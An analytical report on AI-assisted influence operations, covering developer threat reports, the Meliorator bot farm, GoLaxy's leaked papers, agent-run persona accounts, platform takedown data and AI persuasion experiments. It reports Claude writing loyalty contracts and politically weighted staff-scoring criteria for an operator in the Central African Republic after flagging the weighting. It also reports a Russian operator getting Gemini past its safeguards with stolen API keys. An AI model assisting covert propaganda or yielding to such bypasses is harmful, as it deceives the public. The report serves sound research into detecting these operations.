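OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers the technology and tariffs campaign related to Data Center Bandwagon. The campaign spread false claims on X about ChatGPT users' data, and most of its posts had little or no observable engagement. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The companies assigned the ratings below.

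| Operation | How the material travelled | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and tariffs campaign | Accounts on X | One |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Social media comments | Two |
| French agency's false news sites | Its own sites and matching X accounts | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Its own site, social media and Telegram channels | Three (lower end) |
| UAE-linked operation | Fake influencer accounts on several platforms | Three |
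| Bogus Bylines: articles | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
| Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Schools, then Peruvian and Polish media | Five |

Part of this apparently strong pattern comes from how the scale is defined. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its content, so an operation that places an article there will outrank one that doesn't, even if hardly anyone reads the article. A proper test would count readers, but neither company has published readership figures for the placed articles.

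Bogus Bylines offers the fairest comparison, because the same operators used the same company's models for both articles and comments, mostly to write about the same war. The articles got into outlets with established audiences, while the comments drew few likes, views or replies. Anthropic saw a similar contrast among people who used Claude to write for Russian state media. One matching Telegram post had roughly 2,000 views, while other text went out on air. The Burke Institute's record also suggests that an impressive front is not enough by itself. An invented news brand, Focus Lens News, was not enough for another operation either. OpenAI found that the operation's social media accounts gained no significant authentic engagement.

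So real intermediaries probably extend an operation's reach, but it is less clear whether relationships with them do. The schools in Lima appear to have obeyed what they took for an official instruction, which required no relationship. The Polish politician reacted to a news article and, as far as anyone has reported, never dealt with a persona. The Wagner Group had created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, so nobody had to win over its editors. Mia Clark had the most sustained relationships in any of these cases, but her researchers' work has the least documented reach.

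The invented journalists come closest to supporting the stronger claim, since editors at Middle East Monitor published several of them repeatedly. But the editors may have done so only because the articles suited the outlet. To test whether trust grew, an investigator could check if editors accepted later pitches faster, or with fewer changes, than the first ones.

### Why the model looks like a clerk

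AI mostly wrote text and did paperwork, while people handled the work that depended on trust. OpenAI says both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In the Central African case, Claude drew up employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also wrote the criteria the operators used to score staff articles, then recommended which employees to keep or fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria, the operator described the weighting in neutral terms and carried on.

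A selection effect may explain some of this. Much of what OpenAI knows about Mia Clark and the schools comes from reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. When operators use a model only to write posts, its developer sees the posts but no description of the editors or officials they deal with elsewhere. Developers will therefore learn about human relationships mostly from operators who also use the model to write internal reports, even if writing such reports does nothing to make an operation succeed. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the Data Center Bandwagon team also had ChatGPT polish its work reports, but achieved no meaningful breakout.

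Operators may also divide their work between different companies' models. The research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, though Lautman notes that the group did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark. If an operation used one company's model to write its reports and another's to run its personas, the first company would see only the report writing.

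Operators' exaggerations bias the evidence in a different direction. OpenAI found that both October campaigns used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to make themselves look more effective. A Russian employee wants to impress a superior, and a firm for hire wants its client to renew the contract. Published articles are easy to show a superior or client, so internal reports probably emphasize them and omit the pitches that editors ignored. Investigators who start from these reports will find a higher share of successful contacts with gatekeepers than a random sample would contain.

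OpenAI may be able to correct part of this bias for Bogus Bylines, because the operators drafted their pitches in ChatGPT. If it published the number of distinct pitches it saw alongside the resulting articles, outsiders could estimate how often editors accepted a pitch. The estimate would be rough, since some drafts may never have been sent and the operators may have written other pitches elsewhere, but it would be more than we have for the Badani network or Peace Data.

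## Court files, leaked documents and press investigations on automated persona systems

Search warrants, leaked company papers and press investigations have exposed operations that AI developers could not observe because the operators built their own software or ran open-weight models. The evidence from these sources differs from an AI developer's. An investigator with a warrant, for example, can obtain servers and account records but may never see the instructions given to a model.

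### Meliorator kept identities and actions apart

The oldest well-documented case is a Russian "bot farm", software that creates false personas and runs them in bulk. On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to the bot farm. In the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), American, Canadian and Dutch agencies explained how the software, Meliorator, worked.

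According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, a senior employee at RT, Russia's state-run international broadcaster, proposed an in-house bot farm in early 2022 to reach people outside RT's normal broadcasts, and executives agreed. The developers started buying infrastructure that April, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2023, the affidavits allege, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees, and they had access to the bot farm.

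Operators worked from a control panel with one tab for "souls", which were identities, and another for "thoughts", which were automated scenarios. To create a soul, the operator chose an archetype, and the software filled in any details the operator had left blank, such as location, political views and biography. The software then registered the soul on X and stored it in a database. Thoughts included logging in, registering new accounts, liking a post and commenting on it with a video. The operator could apply a thought to one soul or a whole group.

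This separation makes mass production easier. An operator can set up a scenario once and run it through a hundred identities, and if X bans an account, the operator has to replace only the soul. As the agencies describe it, a soul has a biography and an archetype that stays with it for life, but no record of the people it has dealt with. Meliorator therefore had only one of the two defining features of a persistent AI persona, a lasting identity but not a memory of the people it deals with.

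Souls with complete profiles did most of the posting, while nearly blank ones added likes. A third group, built partly from data that a web crawler had collected, repeated disinformation from both bots and real accounts and gained followers through heavy activity. The agencies thought this group looked the most legitimate.

To register a soul, the software needed the code that X emailed to each new account. The operators owned the email domains, so their server could read the code and enter it automatically. CyberScoop reported that the warrants ordered the registrar, Namecheap, to redirect both domains to FBI-controlled servers. This presumably cut the operators off from the codes.

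AI may have played a smaller part than the phrase "AI-enhanced bot farm" suggests. The agencies found AI-generated profile photos, but they name Faker as the tool for creating identities, and programmers commonly use Faker to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. The agencies also found that Meliorator could choose a message's topic and framing to suit the archetype. They published no prompts or saved outputs that would show a language model writing the posts. On the public evidence, the accounts therefore belong at level 1, though they may belong at level 3. They don't qualify for level 4 because their scenarios were preset.

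The Justice Department gave examples of what the accounts posted in October and November 2023. A supposed constituent answered a candidate for federal office with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying Russia's actions in Ukraine. A supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video in which Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces. Another persona, supposedly from a city called Gresham, shared a video claiming that far fewer foreign fighters had joined Ukraine's forces than public estimates suggested. The department's announcement of the case gave no figures for views, followers or replies. By then X had suspended a significant number of the accounts, and it suspended the rest voluntarily.

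Meliorator could receive and answer private messages, which are useful for building relationships, but it generally did not because that would have required responding in real time. Current language models remove that obstacle, so Meliorator's design is a poor guide to what an operator would build today.

### GoLaxy's plan for a persona per target

A Chinese company called GoLaxy planned to do much more with individual targets. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes 399 pages of leaked GoLaxy documents. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered them, and The New York Times first reported on them on 5 August 2025. The company's main product is the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System".

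*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how GoLaxy collects social media data to profile the people it wants to influence, then uses the profiles to engage and manipulate them through adaptive AI personas. In an interview with Lawfare, the researchers discussed a system that collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles. The Record explains that older targeting used perhaps 10 or 20 variables to sort people into crude types, such as single mothers in Michigan. GoLaxy planned to make a persona for one particular target based on what it knew about them, whereas Meliorator's operators started with a type of speaker.

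Much of the leak is sales material, though. NewsDay's *Inside China's surveillance and propaganda industries* lists pitch decks, brochures, sales targets and employee complaints. A pitch deck is good evidence of what a company wants customers to believe it can do. The complaints may be more reliable evidence of what it did, since employees don't write them to win a contract.

The AI Incident Database (2025) summarises three campaigns that press reports attribute to GoLaxy, and each involved a different activity:

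- In 2020, the company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the new National Security Law. This is surveillance.
- In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's zero-Covid policy. This is ordinary posting, at level 1 unless someone can show that a model wrote the posts.
- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). This is advice to a client or sponsor.

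None of these descriptions includes a persona that talked to its intended target. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports Goldstein's statement that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The first DeepSeek models came out in late 2023, too late to be used in the Hong Kong campaign.

Vanderbilt's descriptions of GoLaxy vary in certainty. *The GoLaxy Documents*, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's online archive of the papers, says the firm "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale", while Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says it had "apparently deployed" such campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The second wording fits the evidence better. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company also appears to have been building profiles of thousands of Americans, but a profile does not prove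 that anyone contacted the person.

GoLaxy says it is not affiliated with any government agency. A research institute linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and the researchers think the papers indicate that it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military figures. Defense One (2025) notes that direct government control has not been publicly confirmed. The denial and the papers could both be accurate, because a company can sell to a government without belonging to it.

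### Looking for those personas in Taiwan

Taiwan's local elections in November 2026 gave researchers a chance to look for GoLaxy's methods in use. SETN's news report *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機* relays a claim by Taiwanese security officials that China was already using GoLaxy's system and others to mass-produce personas and persuade people individually. The officials may have evidence they can't publish, but they also have an interest in warning voters about Chinese interference.

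Researchers from Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, found less advanced activity. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a news agency story about coverage in the Times, describes their work in October and November. They used a tool that looks for differences in language, tone and word choice between people and automated accounts, and it identified traditional, AI-powered and hybrid activity. The hybrids, which the researchers called "cyberborgs", combined AI-generated images with content from human operators. Some accounts posted during business hours, as Peace Data's "Alex Lacusta" had done.

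Some accounts posted provocative AI-generated images on Instagram for months, then gradually introduced politics on Threads as the elections approached, which Benson thought showed considerable patience. Those months resemble the waiting period in the cost model, except that the operators used them to gather an audience. Operators can attract thousands of followers with attractive pictures without learning about any of them individually. The researchers did not establish that anyone had used the individually targeted messages described in GoLaxy's papers.

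Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that a week before the vote, Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 suspected accounts to Meta. Doublethink Lab later counted more than 25 million views for posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That averages more than 250,000 views per account, though the average for the other accounts would be much lower if these 100 were the most successful. Neither figure separates accounts run by software from accounts run by staff.

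### Agents on Chinese open-weight models

In February 2025, Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* raised the possibility that operators would use open tools more as these became more powerful and could run locally. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had done this with Chinese models.

The agents opened accounts, posted from them, and coordinated their messages and interactions. Summaries of the Times investigation differ on how much of the work the agents did. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that they handled every stage of a campaign, while Anadolu Agency's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they handled nearly the entire process. Anadolu's weaker claim is safer, because people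 still chose the aims and, in at least one campaign, bought the accounts.

Operators used hundreds of agents to run thousands of accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. If that total covers all the campaigns, the accounts averaged at most about 40 followers each, and some of those followers may also have been fake. But Anadolu gives the figure right after describing the Iranian campaign, so it may cover only that campaign, in which case the average could be much higher.

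The Iranian personas posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. They posted popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Neither summary mentions a journalist who replied. US officials judged the campaigns relatively crude and considered them important mainly because publicly available models had automated work that used to need many people.

The Israeli part of the investigation is the most informative because one of the two companies admitted much of what happened. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used DeepSeek to run accounts that posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost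 engagement, and Sellek said they weren't very successful.

"IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek said, describing the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument. IntelEye could support this explanation by publishing its research plan and showing when it told the platforms about the accounts. Even if the work was research, voters who saw the comments had no way of knowing that.

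The other 9,000 accounts may have been faulty when IntelEye bought them, or platforms may have removed them. Losing nine accounts in ten need not ruin a patient operator. In the earlier cost model, that failure rate would raise the cost of creating each working persona from $50 to $500. The break-even value of a persona run by software would then rise from about $30 to $61 a month, still far below the $273 for one run by a person.

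### How common is this?

Meta offers some support for the Times investigation. In August it had described a "technically significant development" in which operators build AI into automated systems that produce and distribute content with little human involvement. *More sophistication, less slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of Russian and Chinese activity on X, provides the best evidence against treating the campaigns as typical. The number of inauthentic accounts active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country from 2024 through 2026, while their posting volume halved.

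Two Six concludes that these operators are not widely using agents to create accounts, perhaps because they lack the skills or because X is good at stopping agents. They reuse old accounts instead. This is consistent with the Times report, which described some of the first known cases, and with IntelEye, which also started with existing accounts. The analysis covers only one platform and excludes accounts that nobody recognised as inauthentic.

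Operators can also hide from developers without using an open-weight model. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who manipulated Google's Gemini to get past its safeguards and rotated stolen API keys, which let him use paid models on other people's accounts. He had run a pro-Trump Telegram channel for years before he began automating it in September 2025, and he also used Gemini to run a chatbot in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, more than a fifth of the following the Times reported for the agents' accounts. He automated a persona that already had an audience, so the subscriber count doesn't show how large a following an agent could build from nothing.

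### Ranking the evidence

Court files are the strongest evidence that software ran personas in public. Judges issued warrants based on the FBI's sworn affidavits, and X could check the listed accounts against its own records. But the affidavits present only the government's side, and a warrant requires no more than probable cause. The claims about the Kremlin's role are also harder for outsiders to check than the existence of the accounts.

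The Times investigation comes second. Most of what it reports about Iran and China depends on officials and researchers whose evidence readers can't inspect. The IntelEye findings are firmer because the company confirmed the accounts, the agents and the model, though it disputed the purpose.

GoLaxy's papers are the weakest of the three sources as proof that a system was used, but they are better evidence than the other two of what a supplier wanted to build. They also identify a capability that investigators can look for, as the Taiwan researchers did.

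None of these sources documents a persona keeping up a relationship with a real person, though private conversations are the evidence investigators are least likely to find.

If the FBI's search of the 968 Meliorator accounts included their private messages, the FBI could already count how many people wrote to the same persona on several different days, and how often the persona replied.

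## Platform takedown data: what the counts show and miss

Social media platforms hold records that court files and leaks mostly lack: when each account started posting, who wrote to it and how often it answered. But they mainly publish the number of accounts they removed, which is often large but doesn't measure influence.

### Who still publishes

Meta gives the most detail about individual networks. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August and covering mainly the first half of the year, lists account and follower counts for 12 networks that broke Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta published these reports quarterly until May 2025, announced a change of format that August, and released the next one in December. It now reports only twice a year.

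TikTok publishes monthly reports on covert influence operations. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok says it looks for evidence that accounts are coordinating, misleading its users or systems, and trying to manipulate public debate. Meta no longer requires the last condition, so the two companies could classify the same group of accounts differently.

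Google's quarterly bulletin was called the *TAG Bulletin*, after its Threat Analysis Group, through the issue for the end of 2025. The latest issue, *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), came out on 31 July. Each entry gives the number of YouTube channels, blogs or news domains, the languages they used, and usually whom they supported or criticised. Google doesn't define "network" in the issue or report follower counts, views, account ages or AI use, and many entries don't name a country of origin.

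The EU filings cover more companies but are less useful for this question. The European Commission's 24 March announcement, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the companies that filed. These were the first reports since the voluntary code gained formal status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In its filing for July to December 2025, TikTok put fake accounts at 2.46% of its monthly EU users, a figure that includes ordinary spam. TikTok entered "N/A" for the number of actions that resulted from companies sharing information.

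X has no comparable regular report. In August 2026 it announced its first public takedown in years, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, calls platforms' reporting inconsistent and found that only TikTok had published detailed information on covert operations during the period it examined.

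### Recent takedowns side by side

The table compares some recent removals. The Meta dates are publication dates, and "up to" means that some people may have followed both a Facebook Page and an Instagram account.

| Platform and date | What the network did | Accounts | Followers | Origin | AI use reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2026 | Influence for hire in several countries | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | Up to 280,500 | Israel | Yes, automated comments |
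| Meta, August 2026 | Pro-Russian Pages for France and parts of Africa | 14, plus 24 Pages | Up to 189,600 | France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | Yes, type not given |
| Meta, August 2026 | Posed as American activists and students | 35 | 79,400 | Iran | Yes, some posts |
| Meta, August 2026 | Promoted a party in Armenia's election | 38, plus 13 Pages | Up to 20,000 | Russia | Yes, photos and videos |
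| Meta, August 2026 | Promoted the International Burke Institute | 15, plus 9 Pages | Up to 400 | Russia | Yes, photos, videos and biographies |
| Google, May 2026 | Videos on Chinese and US foreign affairs | 5,090 channels | Not given | China | Not given |
| Google, April 2026 | Supported an Indian political party | 992 channels | Not given | India | Not given |
| X, August 2026 | Posted about US data centres | About 200, within 200,000 | Not given | China (suspected) | Not by X, but OpenAI had reported it |

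The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its number of followers. The 12 networks in Meta's data had 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts, nearly three-quarters of them in the Israeli network. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under posts by a few main accounts to increase their reach. The network run from France and Spain had only 14 accounts, yet its Pages had more followers than those of any other network. It spent about $21,400 on adverts, so much of that audience may have come from advertising rather than from relationships its accounts built.

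Which country looks most active also depends on whether networks or channels are counted. China is a distant third in Meta's count of networks but can be first in Google's count of channels. Social Media Today reported Meta's running totals at the end of 2024 as 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China. By August 2026, the totals were 53, 41 and 14. In Google's bulletin, three entries for a single Chinese network add up to 9,173 channels in one quarter, while no Iranian entry exceeds four channels. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* found that Russia accounted for most of the channels in an earlier bulletin.

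The Iranian network in the table may be the Iranian campaign from the New York Times investigation of AI agents, since their personas behaved similarly and their follower totals nearly match. If so, the campaign's followers were concentrated on 31 Instagram accounts, which averaged at least 2,500 each. Meta reports AI-generated content in this network but doesn't mention agents running it.

The "AI use" column is now almost uninformative. Meta found generative AI in every network it described, but the uses ranged from a single profile photo to an automated production system, so a "yes" could mean any level from 1 to 5.

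### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* describes posts about strain on the electricity grid and higher bills, along with cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

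In *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, Stan (2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and thinks X probably suspended them before they could gain a following. X's announcement had 3.2 million views when Stan wrote about it, so far more people almost certainly read about the campaign than saw its posts.

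Searching for one hashtag can't find everything. OpenAI had recorded at least two others in the same material, and the 59 accounts found are less than a third of the 200, so some of the rest may have done better. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions "thousands of followers", but X published no figures to check this against.

X had probably found a campaign that OpenAI had already reported. The illustrations in X's examples also appeared in OpenAI's June report on the "Data Center Bandwagon" operation, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center*, and DiResta thinks at least part of the network is the same. OpenAI saw the operators making the material, while X saw the accounts posting it. Adding up company announcements would count this campaign twice, as it would the Burke Institute, which both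 OpenAI and Meta reported.

The posts that Linvill found also cannot explain much of the opposition to data centres. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from a survey in February and March. The posts all came before that rise, and nobody had engaged with them. DiResta criticises politicians who described 200 accounts on this subject as 200,000 accounts manufacturing the opposition.

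Both companies have a stake in the debate because OpenAI needs data centres, as do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk. That stake may help explain why X chose to publicise these 200 accounts rather than some other part of the network, though it doesn't make either company's findings wrong.

### What X left out

X listed no accounts, gave no engagement figures and did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. The 200 accounts could have been a dedicated campaign or part of a much larger spam operation that also covered other subjects. The date of removal is also unclear. Axios could not establish what action X would take, while Linvill's data suggest that X had suspended many of the accounts seven months earlier.

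The others may have served a purpose that doesn't require followers. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found more than a thousand accounts that filled searches for Chinese city names with adverts for sexual services. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government floods search results with pornography during unrest, using a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered earlier. Zhang's *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (2026) reported his claim in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. X hasn't connected the 200,000 accounts to this practice. If they were part of it, their number would matter a great deal, because spam can bury other people's posts even if nobody likes or believes it.

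Twitter (now X) had disclosed a network of similar size in August 2019. In *China, Which Bans Twitter and Facebook, Is Running a Covert, Anti-Hong Kong*, Newcomb (2019) reported that Twitter had tied 936 accounts to a Chinese state operation against the Hong Kong protests, within a spam network of about 200,000. Newcomb says the spam network amplified the core accounts through retweets, but Zhang reports Twitter's statement that it acted before the spam accounts became "substantially active".

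The two totals match, but the smaller numbers differ because the 936 were accounts Twitter tied to the operation, while the 200 were accounts that had posted on a particular subject. According to Zhang, Twitter disclosed another Chinese operation in 2020, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers. The core made up about 0.5% of the total in 2019 and 14% in 2020, so outsiders can't work out the size of the core from the total alone.

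### Less data for outsiders

The larger difference is that in 2019 Twitter released data on the core accounts, so researchers could read the posts, see whom the accounts had impersonated and check whether anyone had responded. In 2026, Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot.

DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, gives an example of this access from October 2022, when Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 84% of them (592,333) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Without the data, the public would have known only that Twitter had removed six foreign networks before an election.

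The observatory published more than 70 analyses of this kind between 2019 and 2024, then closed. DiResta attributes the closure to political pressure from people who denied the 2020 election result and portrayed such work as censorship. She took part in that dispute, and the critics would describe it differently. But the loss of data is clear from how little X published in August.

Although access to platform data has shrunk in some places, TikTok (2025) reported that it was approving more researchers to use its tools, and Meta shares technical indicators from its investigations. Indicators such as web domains can help others find related accounts, but they don't show whether a persona had any friends.

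### An account is not a persona

Takedown counts include only the accounts that platforms detect. DiResta notes that Stanford researchers found accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. The number of accounts a company removes therefore depends partly on how hard it looks. Meta argues that behaviour-based detection still works against AI-enabled operations because it found the networks in its report that way, but the report would not include networks that escaped such detection.

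Mass registration can greatly inflate takedown totals. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that had been created in bulk, primarily in Pakistan. A program had evidently generated the names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of repeated Hindi consonants. Meta thinks the accounts were being stored for fraud until they looked old enough to use, and it removed them under its fraud policy. If Meta had classified them as an influence operation, the total for its 12 influence networks would have risen more than 300-fold without any increase in readership.

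A single news story can also report totals from different categories. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down 'covert influence networks' targeting Philippines midterm elections* reported that TikTok had shut down three covert networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts. A reader could easily assume that the million accounts belonged to the three networks.

One persona may also have accounts on several platforms, and each platform counts only the accounts it hosts. The Burke Institute's promoters had at most 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram, a tiny fraction of their audience on Telegram. Meta's figures alone would greatly understate the operation's reach.

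A few deep, long-lived personas would have little effect on any of these totals. Suppose a platform removes 200,000 bulk accounts and 20 deep personas in one year, then 190,000 and 60 in the next. The total falls by 5% even though the number of deep personas removed has tripled.

The takedown data would miss some personas. Meta and TikTok look for coordination between accounts, so a persona that has one account and confides in five people privately may not count as a network. A platform could still remove it for using a false identity, but would probably count it only in its general total of fake accounts.

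### Can the data show a move to deeper personas?

There is no shift at present from high-volume output to persona building, although there are some hints of one. Meta describes Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian campaign it tracks, as putting volume ahead of building personas. The organisations behind it have since added several smaller campaigns, including one in Armenia that used a likely AI-generated persona called "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan. But the original campaign continues, having returned with the same methods after stopping for more than a month early in 2026.

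Meta also reports "full-stack synthetic personas", for which operators generate a face, videos of the same invented person, a biography and research articles. These make a profile more complete, but they don't give the persona relationships. Meta's main example is the Burke Institute network, with a few hundred followers. Two Six Technologies concludes that Russian and Chinese accounts on X are behaving more like people. The accounts do post less than before, but that may be because their operators have neglected them.

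Counts of public replies can also mislead. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about American elections. These accounts would seem very sociable if judged by the number of replies they sent. To know whether they formed any relationships, we would need to know how many people answered and how many came back later.

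Platforms could publish the following for each persona without revealing what anyone wrote:

- **Time active under one identity.** The registration date isn't enough, because operators store accounts or buy them from account farms. One Russian network created Facebook Pages months in advance, posted real news on them, then renamed them all just before its campaign in Hungary.
- **Private contacts.** The useful figure is how many outsiders exchanged messages with the persona on, say, three or more separate days. A count of messages sent would mostly measure spam.
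- **Replies received.** These should come from accounts outside the network, since operators often have their own accounts reply to one another.
- **Linked accounts.** A shared label for accounts that present the same invented person would let researchers count personas, including across platforms.

Two Iranian networks that Meta took down were trying to start relationships, but Meta doesn't report whether anyone wrote back. One invented activists, researchers and nurses who posted in African activist groups, and the other tagged American journalists and politicians to propose working together on content.

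These fields would show a shift towards deeper personas as longer active lives, fewer accounts per persona and more repeat contacts. This pattern would not prove that software was responsible, since a platform may be unable to tell a model's messages from an employee's. It might also appear because platforms were getting better at catching long-running personas. To help distinguish better detection from a real shift, platforms could report the networks they found themselves separately from those they learned about through outside tips. If deep personas became more common only in the first group, better detection would be the likelier cause.

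## Experiments on whether AI conversation changes minds and wins trust

Takedown records could show that people kept writing to a persona, but not what they would have thought or done without it. Experiments can better estimate the effect of such contact because researchers randomly assign who talks to the AI. The largest trials measure political persuasion in one conversation with an unfamiliar AI, while others measure trust or attachment over days or weeks. Hardly any have tested political persuasion after repeated contact, although operators of persistent AI personas count on friendship to make the personas' opinions and requests harder to resist.

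### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these studies, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model about it for an average of nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points in the direction the model argued for, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

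GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more (about 2.9 points) through conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more (about 3.6 points). However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that on American political issues, neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results may still be compatible, because a difference of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

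Personalisation also helped very little in the British study, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The result is discouraging for plans like GoLaxy's, although social media profiles might reveal more than a survey form does.

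Telling models to pack the conversation with factual claims worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Deep canvassing, a patient style of conversation that relies on listening and shared experience, did worse than the simple instruction. But packing in factual claims also made models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because telling a model to make up facts reduced its accuracy without making it more persuasive.

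Operators don't need a leading company's model to persuade people in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would shift opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

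Votes can be harder to move than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That was roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland, perhaps because fewer voters there had made up their minds.

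About 1 in 25 Americans, and 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles, said they had moved from not supporting the model's candidate to supporting them, according to The Spokesman-Review. These figures are survey answers, not votes. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used immigration and the minimum wage as test issues, found that newer models are more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, though some models are more persuasive than others.

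To measure what AI adds to persuasion, researchers have to compare a model with a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 6,923 participants who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The models were still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers.

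That advantage disappeared when the researchers held the model to reply lengths and delays similar to the debaters'. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

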